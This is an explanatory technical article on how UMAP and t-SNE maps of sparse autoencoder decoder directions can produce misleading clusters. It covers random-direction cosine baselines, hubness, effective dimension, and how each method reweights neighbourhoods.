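# Visualization artifacts in UMAP and t-SNE maps of sparse autoencoder decoder directions

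## What is a map of decoder directions, and when does it mislead?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part, called a feature, has a direction, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Thousands of these lists are too much to take in by eye, so researchers often flatten them into a two-dimensional picture with one point per feature, usually with the methods t-SNE or UMAP. They look for groups, neighbours and gradual transitions on these feature maps, as a team at the AI company Anthropic did with a UMAP map in 2023.

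UMAP and t-SNE can also produce such patterns when the directions have none. Distinguishing a real family of features from an artifact of the map requires checking the directions in their original high-dimensional space.

### From activations to directions

When a language model processes a piece of text, each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). This vector is the layer's activation. An SAE approximates it as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions. In the notation of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper with the 2023 map:

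x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant bias vector, fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i activates on this input, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has more directions than x has dimensions. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

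The SAE's encoder computes each strength fᵢ(x) as a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus an offset, and sets negative results to zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. Training lowers both the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

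We can use dᵢ to represent the whole feature because, in the formula, feature i adds only a multiple of dᵢ to the reconstruction whenever it is active. Only the size of that multiple changes with the input. Doubling dᵢ and halving fᵢ(x) leaves the sum unchanged, so the length of dᵢ carries no extra information and researchers scale the directions to length one.

Another, more ambitious reason rests on two hypotheses that Templeton and colleagues set out. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use the many almost perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. If both are right and the SAE was trained successfully, the dictionary approximates the model's own directions, and a map of the dictionary is something like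 a map of the model's concepts. If the hypotheses are only partly right, dᵢ is still a well-defined part of the SAE, but it is less closely related to the model.

### Measuring closeness

Two directions are close when the angle between them is small. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. For example, (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) both have length 3, and their products 2, 2 and 4 add up to 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, an angle of roughly 27 degrees. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1), the products 2, −4 and 2 add up to 0, so the vectors are at a right angle. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so ranking neighbours by angle gives the same order as ranking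 them by distance.

Two features with a small angle between their decoder directions add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction, but they may fire on different inputs because the encoder has its own weights. Neel Nanda, who replicated the core results of *Towards Monosemanticity* on another small model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights. Bricken and colleagues describe three features for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their decoder directions are similar, but one fires mostly on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary text. The angles between their encoder weights are larger than those between their decoder directions, which helps keep the features distinct.

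Grouping features by when they fire therefore differs from grouping them by angle. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. The decoder directions were close to perpendicular on average, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.033 to 0.040 depending on the layer. Yet features that were active together formed 6 to 12 modules per layer, which covered at least 96% of the live features. These figures show that one should not expect to learn from angles alone which features work together. The directions may still form groups, because an average over millions of pairs could hide small families of close directions.

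### What t-SNE and UMAP aim to do

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) finds out which points are close neighbours in the original space and arranges the points on the page so that neighbours stay together and the rest lie apart. It makes no attempt to reproduce the large distances, and it lets some neighbours drift away so that the points do not crowd together.

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours and searches for a flat layout that keeps linked points close together. It pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, which makes groups more compact and pronounced (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025, in the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*).

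Some distortion is unavoidable whatever the method. A 512-dimensional space can hold 512 mutually perpendicular unit vectors, all equally far from one another. On a flat page, at most three points can be equally far from one another, so any picture of the 512 must place some pairs closer together than others. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites a more general result that any technique for drawing data in a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents the neighbourhoods of almost all possible inputs.

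### What people read off the map

Viewers most often look for clusters. When they see several points together with empty space around them, they conclude that the features form a family. This is right only if the directions in the group have higher cosine similarities with each other than with directions outside it, and few directions lie in between. Bricken and colleagues, for example, saw clusters for base64 and for Arabic script on their map and concluded that similar features have small angles between their dictionary vectors.

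The gaps between clusters on a map are unreliable. De Bodt and colleagues mapped human genotypes and note that a child of parents from different continents may be placed inside one cluster instead of between two, so the map can exaggerate the separation. A literature review, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), warns more broadly that clusters on such maps may not be clusters in the original space. t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* mentions earlier work on well-clustered real datasets that t-SNE failed to represent faithfully even after reasonable tuning, so the lack of visible groups is weak evidence that there are none.

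A more modest reading of the map is that features lying next to each other are related. This reading doesn't depend on gaps or groups, but it does require that neighbours on the page be among the nearest neighbours in the original space, and nearer than expected by chance. This is easy to check for any single point by listing its nearest directions by cosine similarity and comparing them with its neighbours on the map. The reading holds only at short range. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* notes repeated findings that, in both t-SNE and UMAP, the distance between two clusters on the page does not represent their distance in the original space. A cluster of legal features may therefore appear beside a cluster of medical features without the placement meaning anything.

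In a continuum, the points form a band or thread and the theme changes gradually along it. This reading requires the most assumptions. The original space must contain a chain of directions, each close to the next, with no large jumps, and similarity to the starting direction must fall along the chain. The themes must also change in the same order as the angles from the starting direction, which is a separate fact about what the features respond to.

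Such chains are plausible. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B trace smooth curved shapes for days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures. An SAE can cover such a shape by what they call tiling, with many features that each respond to one stretch of it. If 24 directions tile a circle evenly, neighbours are 15 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.97, and opposite directions have a cosine of −1. A map that showed them as a ring would be faithful.

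A continuum in the model may not appear as a chain of neighbouring directions in the SAE's dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on artificial continuous shapes. On a plain circle, extra features lowered the loss a little by tiling the circle more finely. When the distance from the centre also varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving at roughly two features per dimension. For a circle, that would leave about four directions, at right angles or opposite to each other, with no gradual progression for a map to show. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs fall between these two cases, with fragmented and partly redundant coverage, and concluded that similarity between feature directions may not be enough to find the underlying shape.

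The mapping can also break a real chain of points into separate clusters. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from developing primate brain tissue, whose main structure was a progression in time. UMAP split the cells up and hid the progression, and t-SNE did so even more, but another method, Laplacian eigenmaps, recovered developmental time as its first coordinate.

### Where a misleading pattern comes from

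An artifact is a pattern on the map that comes from the method, its settings or chance and matches no structure in the original space. Researchers also use the word for almost any unwanted result, but the narrower sense is more useful for feature maps.

The mapping method itself is one source of misleading structure. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), who introduced the method in *UMAP*, wrote that it can find structure in the noise of a dataset, much as people find constellations among the stars. They expected the problem to shrink as the sample grows, and they left the detection of spurious maps to further research. The problem arises partly because the method lays out the points as if they lay on some lower-dimensional surface, whether or not they do.

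A map can also mislead because some directions are close by chance, which would happen even if the drawing were perfect. A dictionary of 4,096 features contains more than eight million pairs, and some would have smaller angles than others even if every direction were random. Every point also has a nearest neighbour, however far away it is. If a researcher sets UMAP to use 15 neighbours, it uses 15 for each point, whether their cosine similarities to that point are 0.9 or 0.1. Chance closeness can be measured in the original space, but it does not count as structure because random directions would show just as much of it.

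SAE training can also put directions next to each other. Suppose one feature should fire with strength 6. Two copies with the same direction, firing with strengths 2 and 4, give the same reconstruction and the same total strength, so a penalty on total strength does little to remove the spare copy. Michaud and colleagues trained an SAE with 7,680 features on the image network Inception-v1 and found that a meaningful fraction of the directions had a very close neighbour, possibly for this reason.

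Michaud and colleagues also examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Nearest neighbours there were clearly closer than random directions would be, though few were extremely close. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE where they investigated these neighbours, all of them were dead, meaning they never fired across more than 250 million tokens. They considered the pairs an artifact of training. The pairs are not artifacts in the narrow sense above, because the two directions really do almost coincide and a map that places them together is correct. But it would be a mistake to infer that the language model represents two closely related concepts. Many of the live partners fire on single digits or single letters, and Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had at some stage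 begun to tile a real continuous shape.

Which features are close together in a dictionary depends partly on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs of 32,768 features, all trained on the small language model Pythia-160M and differing only in their random seed. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. This is less serious than it sounds if Bhalla and colleagues are right that different runs can tile the same curved shape in different, equally valid ways. In that case the shape is a property of the model, but a feature's particular neighbours on the map still depend on the run.

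Feature maps can still be useful. De Bodt and colleagues defend two-dimensional maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers should then test by other means, and some users of feature maps are similarly careful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, applies UMAP to normalised decoder directions and calls its role exploratory and qualitative. It also says that the map reveals patterns that emerge naturally from the learned representations, which can be tested for any given pattern.

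The main question about any feature map is whether the same procedure, applied to directions with no structure, would produce a map that could be read the same way. Testing this requires a null dictionary, which is a random or shuffled set of directions that keeps chosen properties of the real dictionary, such as the number of directions and their dimension, but destroys the structure in question. If the null map could be read the same way, the real map is no evidence for that reading, though the reading may still be true and may still show up in direct measurements of angle. If the null map looks different, the mapping method and chance become poor explanations for the pattern. Near-duplicates from SAE training remain a possible explanation, since a set of random directions contains none. Ruling them out requires examining the features themselves, starting with whether they ever fire.

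## How close together are random directions in a high-dimensional space?

The simplest null dictionary is a set of directions drawn independently and uniformly at random. Probability theory gives the distribution of the angles between them. The running example is 4,096 such directions in 512 dimensions, the same size as A/1, the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

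### The cosine of two random directions

Take two random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions. No direction is special, so we can turn the space until u points along the first axis. The cosine similarity is then just v₁, the first entry of v. This entry is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and all have the same mean, so the mean of v₁² is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

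σ = 1/√d

In 512 dimensions σ is 0.0442, which corresponds to an angle of 90 degrees give or take 2.5.

The whole distribution is known too. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the cosine c as a constant times (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2). When c is small, 1 − c² is close to e^(−c²), so for large d the density is close to e^(−dc²/2), a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√d. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times its standard deviation. The mean absolute cosine is therefore

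√(2/(πd)) ≈ 0.798 × 0.0442 ≈ 0.035

About 95% of pairs have a cosine between −0.087 and 0.087. But UMAP and t-SNE build a feature map from each point's closest neighbours, and those pairs are far from typical.

### The nearest neighbour and the closest pair

Each direction in the example has 4,095 others to be close to. Let Q(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above the mean. The expected number of other directions above that level is 4,095 × Q(z). If this number is m, the chance that there are none is roughly e^(−m), which equals one half when m is 0.693. The median cosine to the nearest neighbour follows in three steps:

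- Q(z) = 0.693 / 4,095 ≈ 0.00017
- z ≈ 3.58
- cosine ≈ 3.58 × 0.0442 ≈ 0.16

About 15 of the 4,095 other directions should have a cosine at or above that of the fifteenth neighbour, so Q(z) is 15/4,095, or 0.0037. This gives z ≈ 2.68 and a cosine of about 0.12.

The closest pair in the whole dictionary has the highest cosine of 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 pairs. Setting Q(z) = 0.693 / 8,386,560 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ gives z = 5.23 and a cosine of about 0.23. The two directions in this pair are 77° apart, whereas a direction is typically 81° from its nearest neighbour and 83° from its fifteenth nearest.

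The estimate of 0.23 could be off because the pairs share directions, so they are not fully independent, and because a normal curve may be inaccurate more than five standard deviations out. Cai and colleagues prove that any two of the cosines are independent, and that this is enough for the calculation to hold in the limit. They also show that, for the closest pair among n directions, d cos² − 4 ln n + ln ln n converges to a fixed distribution when ln n grows no faster than √d. In the example, this limit gives a median cosine of 0.226, the normal curve gives 0.231, and integrating the exact density gives 0.229, all of which round to 0.23.

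The number of directions determines how many standard deviations from the mean the neighbours lie, and the dimension determines the size of one standard deviation. The table gives results of the same calculation for two other dimensions, 768 (the width of small language models such as Pythia-160M) and 2,304 (the width of Gemma 2 2B), and for a dictionary 32 times larger.

| Dimensions | Directions | Standard deviation | Mean absolute cosine | Nearest neighbour | Fifteenth neighbour | Closest pair |
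|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,096 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 512 | 131,072 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 768 | 131,072 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 2,304 | 131,072 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Dictionary size n has little effect on these cosines because ln n grows slowly. To leading order, the nearest-neighbour cosine grows like √(2 ln n / d) and the cosine of the closest pair like 2√(ln n / d), where d is the dimension. Both formulas overestimate the cosines at these sizes, so they are better for seeing the trend than for computing a baseline. Dimension has a larger effect, and quadrupling it halves every cosine in the table.

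A cosine of 0.2 between two decoder directions can be weak or strong evidence that they are related, depending on the dictionary. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, about 20 pairs exceed 0.2 by chance. In 2,304 dimensions, 0.2 is more than nine standard deviations above the mean, so chance would essentially never produce such a pair.

Two random directions in any of these spaces are extremely unlikely to have a very high cosine. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the probability of a random unit vector falling within a given cosine of a fixed one decays exponentially with dimension. In one of the paper's baselines, decoder directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. By the exact density, the probability that two independent random directions in 512 dimensions are that close is below 10⁻¹¹⁰. Chance therefore does not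 explain the pairs with cosines above 0.97 that Michaud and colleagues found in Gemma Scope.

### Almost equal distances

Two unit vectors at a right angle are √2, or 1.414, apart. In the example, the distances have a standard deviation of 0.031 around that value, and 95% of them lie between 1.35 and 1.47. Of the eight million pairs, the closest is about 1.24 apart and the farthest about 1.57. In three dimensions, some pairs among 4,096 random directions would almost coincide, and others would be almost opposite, nearly 2 apart.

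This is called distance concentration. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) describes it as the spread of distances shrinking relative to their average as the dimension grows. For random directions, the ratio of spread to average is about 1/(2√d), or 0.022 in the example.

Points that are all equally far apart form a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle for three points or a regular tetrahedron for four. Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005) proved in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* that a fixed number of random points approaches this shape as the dimension grows. To illustrate this, they drew ten samples of three normally distributed points and laid each triangle flat. The triangles had no common shape in 2 dimensions, were roughly equilateral in 20, and were almost perfectly equilateral in 20,000. Nearly all the remaining randomness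 was in the triangles' orientation.

The theorem does not quite cover a dictionary, which has many more directions than dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 513 equidistant points, so 4,096 directions cannot form a regular simplex. Hall and colleagues say that a similar treatment works when the number of points also grows, provided the dimension grows faster than the square of that number. Here the square is nearly 17 million, far more than 512. Cai and colleagues give a more useful result, which is that even the largest departure from a right angle shrinks to zero as long as ln n becomes small relative to d. In the example, ln n is 8.3 and d is 512. The directions are therefore close to equidistant, with every distance near 1.414, but the distances cannot all be exactly equal.

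Those small differences decide which directions enter a neighbour list, and the list is always full, even for random directions. In the example, the fifteenth neighbour is on the list and the sixteenth is not, although they typically differ by only about 0.001 in cosine, or 0.06 of a degree. Only the cosines can show whether the neighbours are closer than expected by chance, which in this example would give cosines of 0.12 to 0.16. Methods that keep only the ranking lose this information. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* also shows that t-SNE's output is highly unstable for points near a simplex.

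### Hubs

Point A can be among point B's 15 nearest neighbours without B being among A's, so the number of neighbour lists a point appears in varies, although the average is always 15. In many kinds of high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, appear in a great many lists, and many others, called antihubs, appear in few or none.

Radovanović and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 random points with independent, normally distributed coordinates. They counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of another, and measured the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few counts are far higher than the rest. With straight-line distance, the skewness was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. The hubs were the points nearest the centre of the cloud. A central point is somewhat closer to the other points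 in any dimension, but this difference grows with dimension while the other distances become nearly equal, so the central point becomes a nearest neighbour of far more points.

The hubs disappeared when Radovanović and colleagues compared the same normal points by cosine, so random decoder directions should not be expected to have them. Cosine ignores length and compares only positions on a sphere, and no point on an evenly covered sphere is more central than another. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) confirmed this in *GICDM* with 20,000 points in 32 dimensions, where the normal cloud had hubs and the uniform sphere had none. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) proves that a uniform distribution on the sphere has its mean at the centre and the same density everywhere, so neither of the known causes of hubs is present.

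Even without hubs, some points appear in more nearest-neighbour lists than others. If these appearances are due to chance, the number per point roughly follows a Poisson distribution. With lists of 15 neighbours, its standard deviation is about 4. With lists of one, about 37% of points are not the nearest neighbour of any other point. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, counted how often each point appeared among the ten nearest neighbours of other points in normally distributed data. In the highest dimension they tried, scaling the vectors to unit length cut the skewness of these counts from 11.62 to 0.37. A Poisson distribution with mean 10 has a skewness of 0.32, so chance accounts for nearly all of the remaining skewness.

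Hubs in a real dictionary therefore indicate that its directions are not spread uniformly over the sphere. Scaling directions to length one does not prevent hubs. Salvy and colleagues note that any uneven coverage of the sphere brings them back. One of the models that Nielsen and Hansen trained with unit-length text vectors still had a skewness of 8.79 on a collection of newsgroup posts.

A shared component is enough to make some features appear on many more neighbour lists than others. Suppose every direction in the example is partly aligned with one common direction, most with a cosine of 0.2. Two such directions then have an average cosine of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 instead of 0. A feature whose cosine with the common direction is 0.3 has an average cosine of 0.06 with the rest, and one at 0.1 has an average of 0.02. These small differences have a large effect because neighbour lists include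 only the extreme tail of the cosines. Repeating the earlier calculation puts the first feature on nearly 50 lists and the second on about 4, against an average of 15. The first would seem related to a large part of the dictionary only because it has more of the shared component.

In real datasets, which usually contain clusters, Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs tend to lie near the centre of their own cluster, so a hub could be its cluster's most typical member. Other hubs are accidental. The newsgroup collection contained 268 texts that were empty or only blank space. Ten of them each appeared in over 100 neighbour lists and 252 appeared in none, presumably because the texts had the same vector and ties always went to the same ten. Dead features with nearly identical directions could create hubs in a dictionary in the same way, so it is worth checking the most-listed features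 before interpreting their neighbours.

### When the dimensions are unequal

So far we have treated every dimension equally. Real directions may concentrate in some dimensions and hardly use others, in which case the space behaves as if it had fewer dimensions. Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness, their measure of hubs, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates but 0.80 with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions the data vary in. One dataset described each handwritten digit by 216 numbers but had an intrinsic dimension of only about 8. Its skewness rose from 0.826 to 5.493 when they shuffled the values within each coordinate, which removed the dependence between coordinates.

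For cosines, a different and simpler measure does the job. Salvy and colleagues derive near-perpendicularity by taking two vectors with independent normal entries of variance 1. The sum of the entry-by-entry products has variance d and each squared length is close to d, so the cosine has a standard deviation of about √d / d, which is 1/√d again. Now let entry i have variance λᵢ. The variance of the sum becomes λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d², and each squared length is close to λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d. The standard deviation of the cosine is then about 1/√d_eff, where

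d_eff = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

This is the effective number of dimensions, also known as the participation ratio. It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single dimension has all the variance. If the entries are correlated, the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors' components are uncorrelated.

Suppose that 64 of the 512 dimensions in the example have variance 10 and the other 448 have variance 1. The variances add up to 64 × 10 + 448 = 1,088, and their squares to 64 × 100 + 448 = 6,848. The effective dimension is 1,088² / 6,848, or about 173, although the directions still use all 512 dimensions. The standard deviation of the cosine rises from 0.044 to 0.076, the typical nearest-neighbour cosine from 0.16 to about 0.27, and the cosine of the closest pair from 0.23 to roughly 0.4. Compared with uniform random directions,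 almost every nearest neighbour in this dictionary would look suspiciously close, even though the directions are independent and contain no families.

The last two figures are rougher estimates than the standard deviation. The formula matches the overall spread of the cosines, but directions weighted towards the high-variance dimensions have more close neighbours than the rest, which affects the tail of the distribution. Generating random directions with the same variances and measuring their cosines is a safer way to estimate nearest neighbours and closest pairs. The near-equality of distances is more robust. *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions* (Ahn, Marron and colleagues, 2007) derives the simplex picture without assuming, as Hall and colleagues did, that the variables are almost independent.

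If the directions in a real dictionary average out to zero, the mean squared cosine over all pairs is about 1/d_eff, so dividing 1 by that mean gives an estimate of the effective dimension. The estimate does not distinguish broad unevenness from a few tight families, because both raise the mean. In the 4,096-direction example, a single family of 50 directions with mutual cosines of 0.9 would lower the estimate from 512 to about 483. A random dictionary with an effective dimension of 483 would have slightly higher cosines everywhere but no such family.

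## How do t-SNE and UMAP turn small differences of angle into visible groups?

t-SNE and UMAP rescale each direction's neighbourhood separately before arranging the points on the page, which enlarges small differences between cosines and shrinks large ones. In the running example of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, a direction's 15 nearest neighbours have cosines of only about 0.16 to 0.12. After rescaling, these neighbours can attract it as strongly as neighbours with cosines from 0.9 to 0.5.

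### How t-SNE turns cosines into affinities

t-SNE first gives each point i a total of 1 to divide among all the other points, with the largest shares going to the closest. The share that goes to point j is

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over every point except i. These shares are the input affinities. The scale σᵢ sets how fast they fall with distance, and each point has its own.

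For directions of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is the cosine. The numerator is then exp(−1/σᵢ²) × exp(cᵢⱼ/σᵢ²). The first factor is the same for every j, so it cancels:

p(j|i) = exp(cᵢⱼ/σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(cᵢₖ/σᵢ²)

Affinities therefore depend on the differences between a point's cosines, not on how large the cosines are. A point whose neighbours have cosines of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 would have the same affinities if all its cosines were 0.7 lower.

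Users set σᵢ indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is e^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) ln p(j|i) is the entropy of the point's affinities. If all of a point's affinity is divided equally among 30 others, its perplexity is 30. A larger σᵢ spreads the affinity over more points and raises the perplexity, so t-SNE can try a value of σᵢ for each point and adjust it up or down until the perplexity matches the chosen one.

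This search also cancels out the overall scale of the differences. If all the gaps between a point's cosines were ten times wider, the search would find a σᵢ² ten times larger, and every affinity would stay the same.

In the running example with a perplexity of 30, the typical σᵢ² is about 0.0115, based on the expected spacing of the ordered cosines. Every extra 0.0115 of cosine therefore multiplies the affinity by e (about 2.7). The nearest neighbour's cosine is only 0.04 higher than the fifteenth's, but its affinity is roughly 30 times as large. Its affinity is also about a million times that of a direction at a right angle to the point. The nearest neighbour receives around 30% of the point's total affinity, although it is the nearest only by chance.

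Finally, t-SNE averages the two directions of each pair and divides by the number of points n:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

All the pᵢⱼ add up to 1. Each point's initial weights on the other points also add up to 1, so however far a point is from the rest, its pairs account for at least 1/(2n) of the total, where n is the number of points.

### How t-SNE arranges the points

In the map, t-SNE measures the similarity of two points at distance dᵢⱼ as 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²), then divides by the sum over all pairs to get the output affinity qᵢⱼ. This curve has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly at large distances. An older version of the method used a bell curve, which falls much faster.

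The heavy tail spreads differences in affinity over long distances on the page. Two points must be √29, or about 5.4, units apart to be 30 times less similar than two points in the same spot. With the bell curve exp(−d²), 1.8 units would be enough. For a ratio of a million, the distances are about 1,000 and 3.7 units. No flat layout can match all these distances at once, but they show how strongly the method pushes neighbours and non-neighbours apart.

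t-SNE then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which measures how far the output affinities are from the input affinities. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, write the part that depends on the layout as the sum of an attraction and a repulsion:

Σ pᵢⱼ log(1 + dᵢⱼ²) + log Σ 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²)

The attractive term in the loss is smallest when all the points coincide, and the repulsive term falls whenever any two points move apart. Attraction is strong only between pairs with a high input affinity, whereas repulsion acts on all pairs regardless of affinity. Zhang, Gilbert and Steinerberger (2022) point out in *May the force be with you* that the two forces on a point in the finished layout are usually still present but cancel each other. A point may therefore sit where it does because several distant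 groups are pulling it in different directions.

t-SNE also multiplies the attraction by 12 for the first several hundred iterations, a phase called early exaggeration, and then returns it to normal strength, according to *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017). The same paper describes late exaggeration, which strengthens attraction again at the end so that clusters contract and are easier to tell apart. A map made with late exaggeration has wider gaps than an ordinary one made from the same affinities.

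The layout also depends on where the points start, because the forces that reduce the loss can balance in many different layouts. Haridas and Murray studied data that look the same from every angle around a centre, and so have no clusters. They constructed infinitely many balanced layouts for such data, some with spurious clusters. Their main result rests on two unproved conjectures, and t-SNE may not reach these layouts in practice. They also observe that a layout with a lower loss can show the clusters less accurately, so choosing the run with the lowest loss does not ensure an accurate map.

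### How UMAP weights its links

UMAP keeps a fixed number k of neighbours for each point, which users set with n_neighbors, and ignores all other pairs. It gives the link from i to its neighbour j the weight

w(i→j) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance in the original space and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. Subtracting ρᵢ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of exactly 1, so every point has at least one link of full strength. UMAP then searches for the σᵢ that makes the k weights add up to log₂ k, a total that McInnes and colleagues chose on the basis of experiments. For k = 15 it is 3.91.

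If UMAP measures distance as 1 minus the cosine, then dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ is the nearest neighbour's cosine minus cᵢⱼ, so only differences between cosines remain, as in t-SNE. For example, suppose two directions each have 15 neighbours with evenly spaced cosines. The first direction's cosines run from 0.16 down to 0.12, as we would expect in a random dictionary. The second direction belongs to a tight family, and its cosines run from 0.9 down to 0.5.

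| Neighbour | Cosine in the random dictionary | Cosine in the tight family | UMAP weight in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.160 | 0.900 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.157 | 0.871 | 0.75 |
| 5th | 0.149 | 0.786 | 0.31 |
| 10th | 0.134 | 0.643 | 0.07 |
| 15th | 0.120 | 0.500 | 0.02 |
| Sum of all 15 weights | | | 3.91 |

The search gives σᵢ = 0.0098 for the random direction and 0.098 for the one in the family. Both the gaps and the scale are ten times larger in the family, so the weights are identical. With straight-line distance, the weights differ slightly (the second neighbour in the family gets 0.70), but both sets still add up to 3.91. UMAP's software counts a point as its own first neighbour, so a setting of 15 gives 14 links, but this does not affect the comparison.

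A link can have different weights, a and b, in its two directions, so UMAP combines them as a + b − ab. This is the probability that at least one of two independent events with probabilities a and b happens. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.31 combine to 0.83. A link that exists in only one direction keeps its weight.

Even when the weights are equal, a family differs from a random neighbourhood in how its members connect to each other. In a family of 16 directions that all list one another, the 15 neighbours of any member form 105 pairs, all of them linked. In the random dictionary, two directions that each have a cosine of 0.13 with a third have an expected cosine with each other of only 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.02. The chance that one lists the other is therefore about 1%, so we expect about one linked pair among the 105. UMAP does not preserve the family's higher cosines, but it does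 preserve the dense links among its members.

### How UMAP arranges the points

UMAP measures the similarity of two points on the page as 1/(1 + a·d^(2b)), where d is the distance between them. It chooses a and b so that the similarity stays close to 1 up to the distance min_dist and then falls off exponentially. McInnes and colleagues state a loss that is lowest when the similarities on the page equal the combined weights from the original space. Under this loss, nearly every pair of points without a link would repel at full strength.

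Computing all these repulsions would take too long, so the software samples them. In each round, it selects each link with a probability equal to its weight. It pulls the two ends of a selected link together, then pushes one end away from randomly chosen points, five by default.

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what this sampling does on average. The attraction has the strength McInnes and colleagues intended, but the repulsion between points i and j has a weight of

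r = (Dᵢ + Dⱼ) m / 2n

instead of nearly 1. Here m is the number of random points per selected link, and D is the total weight of a point's links, typically close to log₂ k. With 4,096 points, k = 15 and m = 5, r is about 0.005. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) similarly puts the actual repulsion at about m log(k)/n of the stated one.

With so little repulsion, UMAP's target similarity for a linked pair of weight w is w/(w + r). In the example, a weight of 1 gives a target of 0.995, and a weight of 0.31 gives 0.98. Even the fifteenth neighbour, with a weight of 0.017, has a target of 0.78, which would rise to 0.99 in a dictionary of 131,072 features. The sixteenth neighbour has a target of zero, even if its cosine is barely lower, unless the point is on that neighbour's own list. UMAP thus turns a gradual decline in similarity into a nearly binary distinction between features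 that are on a neighbour list and features that are not.

Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on gene-activity data from the worm *C. elegans*, using 30 neighbours per cell. They inverted the weights so that the thirtieth neighbour had a stronger link than the first. The map looked much the same and was, if anything, more compact, which means that differences in closeness among a cell's 30 neighbours had little effect on UMAP's output.

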